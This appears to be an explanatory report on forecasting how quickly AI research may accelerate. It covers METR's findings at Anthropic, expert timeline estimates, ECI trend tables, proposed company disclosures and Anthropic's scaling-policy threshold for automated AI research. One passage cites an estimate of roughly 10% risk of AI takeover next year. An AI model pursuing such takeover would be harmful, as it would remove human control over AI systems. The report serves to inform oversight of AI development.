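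Few of the model's runs passed the filter. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, Daniel Kokotajlo's. Either the model was too cautious or the measurement is too high. Suppose the chance really was 4%, and METR would report such an acceleration 80% of the time if it was real and 15% if it wasn't. METR's report would then raise the chance to only 18%. Lifland and colleagues instead suspect that their model was wrong. That is reasonable, since the 4% was only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but it makes the February date depend heavily on METR's estimate. The methods also share some evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

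Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual change in 2018, said in a November interview that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's assessment and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. His forecast doesn't contradict his earlier argument, because progress without jumps can still be very fast.

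Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of returns to research for different kinds of software and now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether better software on a fixed stock of chips could bring something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

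Others fall in between. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Academics have given far later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which their median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. They answered long before this autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment. Their answers also depended heavily on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. A combination of prediction markets cited in the same article gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030.

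### How good have past forecasts been?

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, which its writers later checked. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. If progress had continued at the 65% pace, the take-off that the scenario fits into 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, about a year and a half instead of one year.

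The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best model would solve 85% of the tasks in one version of SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Participants in a separate forecasting survey for 2025 made similar errors. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

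More recently, most surprises have been developments that came earlier than forecast. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that AI might double the speed of companies' research in early 2028. METR reported roughly doubled progress at Anthropic in October 2026, though AI did not account for all of the increase. Superforecasters and the Metaculus community were also far too cautious in their forecasts about the Millennium problems.

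This record is a reason to move cautious forecasts somewhat earlier. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of take-off, because nearly all these predictions concern when AI reaches a certain level, not how fast it improves afterwards.

### Why a few months of data can't decide

Suppose the record ECI score used to rise 14 points a year and the pace has just doubled to 28. The table shows how many points the score then gains if the pace slows, stays the same or keeps increasing.

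| Time since the doubling | Pace halves every six months | Pace stays at 28 a year | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 9 months | 13 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| 12 months | 15 | 28 | 40 | 61 |

After three months, the steady pace and the fastest pace lead to scores little more than a point apart. Releasing a model three weeks earlier or later could hide that difference. After six months the gap is about six points, which one unusual model could still explain, since Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by roughly that much. After nine months the gap is 16 points, and one unusual model would be a poor explanation for it.

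By the end of the year, the two futures are very different. At the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, a 28-point rise in the index corresponds to about 74 times as much effective compute, and a 61-point rise to about 11,000 times as much. Cotra notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We might therefore be able to use the index to tell the two apart clearly only when a sudden take-off was nearly over.

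There is also little reason yet to assume that the acceleration will fade. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Measuring the causes of progress could give an earlier warning than waiting for the index's trend to change.

### Progress with fixed chips and staff

If AI research can sustain its own acceleration, a company's progress should keep getting faster even after it stops adding chips and people. Otherwise progress should slow down. The growth equation shows by how much. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when the inputs stop growing, and λ and β both equal 1. One year later, the pace depends on the strength of the feedback loop:

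| Strength of the loop | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency after a year |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.56 | 2.1-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold |
| 1.2 | 4.1-fold |

A leading company could test this on one research group, though it is unlikely to freeze its whole research budget to do so. It would give the group fixed staff and computing power for a year, with a single goal, such as training a model to a given standard as cheaply as possible. It would then compare the group's progress in the second half of the year with its progress in the first.

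Such a group is hard to isolate. If it uses new models that the rest of the company trained on more chips, it still benefits from growing inputs. If it uses only models it has trained itself, it may be too small to represent the whole company. A researcher outside the company can also miss growth in research inputs. The company can move chips from serving customers to research without changing its total computing power, and people hired last year may only now be becoming productive.

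Any acceleration would also have to last, because AI could speed up progress temporarily by improving only some parts of training. Acceleration that continued through several doublings of efficiency would be much stronger evidence of a sudden take-off than a single quarter of fast progress.

### What each better model adds to research

A company could get an earlier answer by measuring how much more research its teams do with each new model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive, and that the recent figure was about 9%. If a sudden take-off is coming, the figure should rise from one model to the next and pass 15%. If it levels off below that, progress will depend on adding chips and staff.

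The best way to measure this is the randomised trial described earlier, in which research teams get models of different strengths. Repeating a modest trial with every major model would be more useful than running one very precise trial, because the trend matters as much as the level.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. It falls to 7% with the faster algorithmic progress considered earlier and rises to 26% with the lower ECI slope. A measured 9% could therefore be above or below the threshold, so a company that ran the trial would still need good data on its algorithms.

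A company could also count how many of the technical advances in a new model came from AI, by logging every change that improved its training method and who proposed, tested and approved it. METR reported that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, so a run of such contributions would be a notable change. But counts can mislead, since a hundred small improvements may matter less than one new architecture, and credit is hard to divide when an idea emerged from a long exchange between a researcher and a model.

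### The time between model generations

In a sudden take-off, companies would have to produce large improvements at ever shorter intervals. If each new generation gains seven ECI points and progress runs at 28 points a year, a generation appears every three months. If the pace then doubles every six months, a year later one appears about every three weeks. In a gradual take-off, the interval might shrink for a while and then settle at the time it takes to train and test a model.

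Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August 2026, so that a discovery about training helps only once a company has trained an AI model with it. They found that this made a very fast take-off less likely.

Release dates are a poor guide to whether a take-off is sudden or gradual. Todd points out that Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 in less than three months and that Mythos Preview came about two months later, which looks like a shortening cycle. But Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't make its models five times larger every two months. Companies can also split one improvement into several releases, or release a model early because a competitor has released one.

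Companies' internal records would be more informative. They show when each training run began, when the model first helped with research, and how much better it was than the previous model. The date it first helped with research matters because a model can be useful before its training ends. OpenAI's agents worked on the Millennium problems using a model that had been in training for only a few days. If companies routinely used partly trained models to develop the next generation, the length of a full training run would limit the speed of take-off less than it seems to.

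### Tasks that are hard to check

A take-off could be sudden in programming and mathematics but gradual in everything else. To tell whether AI is approaching superintelligence, researchers have to test it on work that a computer can't grade, such as choosing a research programme, negotiating or running a project for months. AI's abilities in this work should start to rise soon after those in programming and mathematics if better learning methods overcome the shortage of data, and fall further behind if they don't.

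METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

They then imagined that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%, so this result would remove most of the disagreement. If AI had beaten people only on day-long research tasks, neither group would have changed its mind much, because many of them already expected that. The sample was very small, but it illustrates how little people learn from an impressive result that both sides expected.

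Erdil, a leading sceptic, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the popular store Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Since a sceptic expects these feats, they would likewise be weak evidence for a sudden take-off, though their absence would count against one.

A month-long project also needs a fair judge. Reviewers may favor a proposal for its writing rather than its ideas, and an AI grader may miss the same flaws as the model. One remedy is to carry out a random sample of proposals from people and AI, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing who wrote which. That is expensive, and some research directions show their value only after years.

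An employer could also give a model the same job for six months and measure whether it improves as a new employee would. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. Steady improvement in such a test would remove an important reason to expect delay outside programming. A lack of improvement would be less conclusive, since the next model might succeed.

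### Models that companies haven't released

The public sees a model only after its developer decides to sell it. The gap between the best internal model and the best public one should grow in a sudden take-off and stay fairly stable in a gradual one. Suppose the internal model is always four months ahead. At the old pace of 14 ECI points a year, the gap is about 5 points. If the pace doubles to 28 and then keeps doubling every six months, after a year the same four-month lead would be about 30 points. The gap could grow further if companies kept their best models for research instead of selling them.

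Only companies and evaluators with access to internal models can measure the gap between internal and released models. They would need to run the same tests on both and report the gap in months as well as points, because a growing gap in points may just mean that progress is faster overall. Companies also delay releases for reasons unrelated to a take-off, such as safety testing or a shortage of chips for customers. And the gap can shrink because a company releases its models sooner, even while its research accelerates.

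### Economic doubling times

By Christiano's test, a take-off is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Businesses would therefore see growth rise long before AI became superintelligent. In a sudden take-off, the economy might look ordinary until AI was already superintelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures are evidence against a broad economic acceleration already being under way, but only weak evidence against a sudden take-off, which could begin inside a few AI companies.

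Economic statistics are also slow and can mislead. Building data centres adds to output before the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Free or cheap services can be worth far more to people than they add to measured output. Revenue is quicker to measure, but it depends on prices and on how many chips a company can spare for customers. If a company moved chips from serving customers to improving its AI, its progress could accelerate while its revenue stalled.

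The price of computing power may respond sooner. Todd explains that it has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in spring 2026 it had risen 30% in four months. A leading chip of the previous generation rented for about $2 an hour. If such a chip could run an AI worker as capable as an American office worker, companies might bid the price up towards $50 an hour. A large and lasting rise would therefore suggest that the value of AI's work was growing faster than the supply of chips. A temporary shortage or one very popular product could also raise prices, so a few months of increases wouldn't be enough to show this.

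People who agree about AI progress could still disagree about what it will do to the economy. METR's pilot survey also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they imagined AI progress becoming three or ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained.

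### What AI companies could publish

Most of these tests need information that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues listed figures that they think companies could measure and share. The most useful are below.

| Data | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether algorithms would keep improving without more chips |
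| Number of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human effort is growing |
| Computing power used for experiments, by field | Whether a lack of experiments is holding research back |
| Computing power used to run AI researchers | How much of research effort comes from AI |
| Total research spending and an index of input prices | How fast research effort is growing overall |
| Results on real training problems for people, AI and mixed teams | How well AI can replace or assist researchers |
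| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes to discovery |

The price index matters because spending alone can be a misleading measure of research effort. If a company triples its research spending while the average price of what it buys falls by 20%, its research effort rises 3.75-fold. No existing index fits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly and salaries don't.

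Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish what they spend on data and how much computing power they use after pretraining. They suggest interviewing staff about where AI is still weak, because a benchmark can miss a weakness that every researcher in the company knows about.

Companies will resist publishing some of this, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment show. But the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on growth rates and shares, not absolute amounts. A company could report that its experimental compute had grown 2.8-fold and made up half its research spending without revealing how many chips it had or what it did with them. An independent auditor could check the underlying figures in private. Even growth rates reveal something about a company's strategy, so companies would be more willing to publish them if their competitors had to do the same.

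### What Anthropic's threshold already requires

Anthropic has committed itself to tracking some of these signs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

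1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

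To apply this test, Anthropic has to keep a consistent measure of capability, estimate a baseline and separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs. Requiring three generations for the baseline makes one unusually good or bad model less likely to distort the comparison. Using the fastest past rate also reduces the risk of mistaking a recovery from a slow period for an acceleration.

The policy also covers unreleased models. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed. If a report covers models that have crossed the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly.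 The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish its capability index, computing power or measurements of uplift.

The threshold is better for detecting an acceleration than for predicting where it will lead. In the earlier comparison of ECI trends, the pace has just doubled in every column, including the one where the acceleration soon fades. Anthropic would need other evidence to judge whether the acceleration was likely to grow, and the most useful evidence would come from the tests with fixed inputs and with models of different strengths.

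Anthropic also decides whether it has met the conditions, and it can change them. It published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. In March 2025, it had split its thresholds for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Before anyone has seen the next model's scores, an outside body could agree with the company on the index, the baseline and the size of the acceleration that counts. This would limit the company's discretion.
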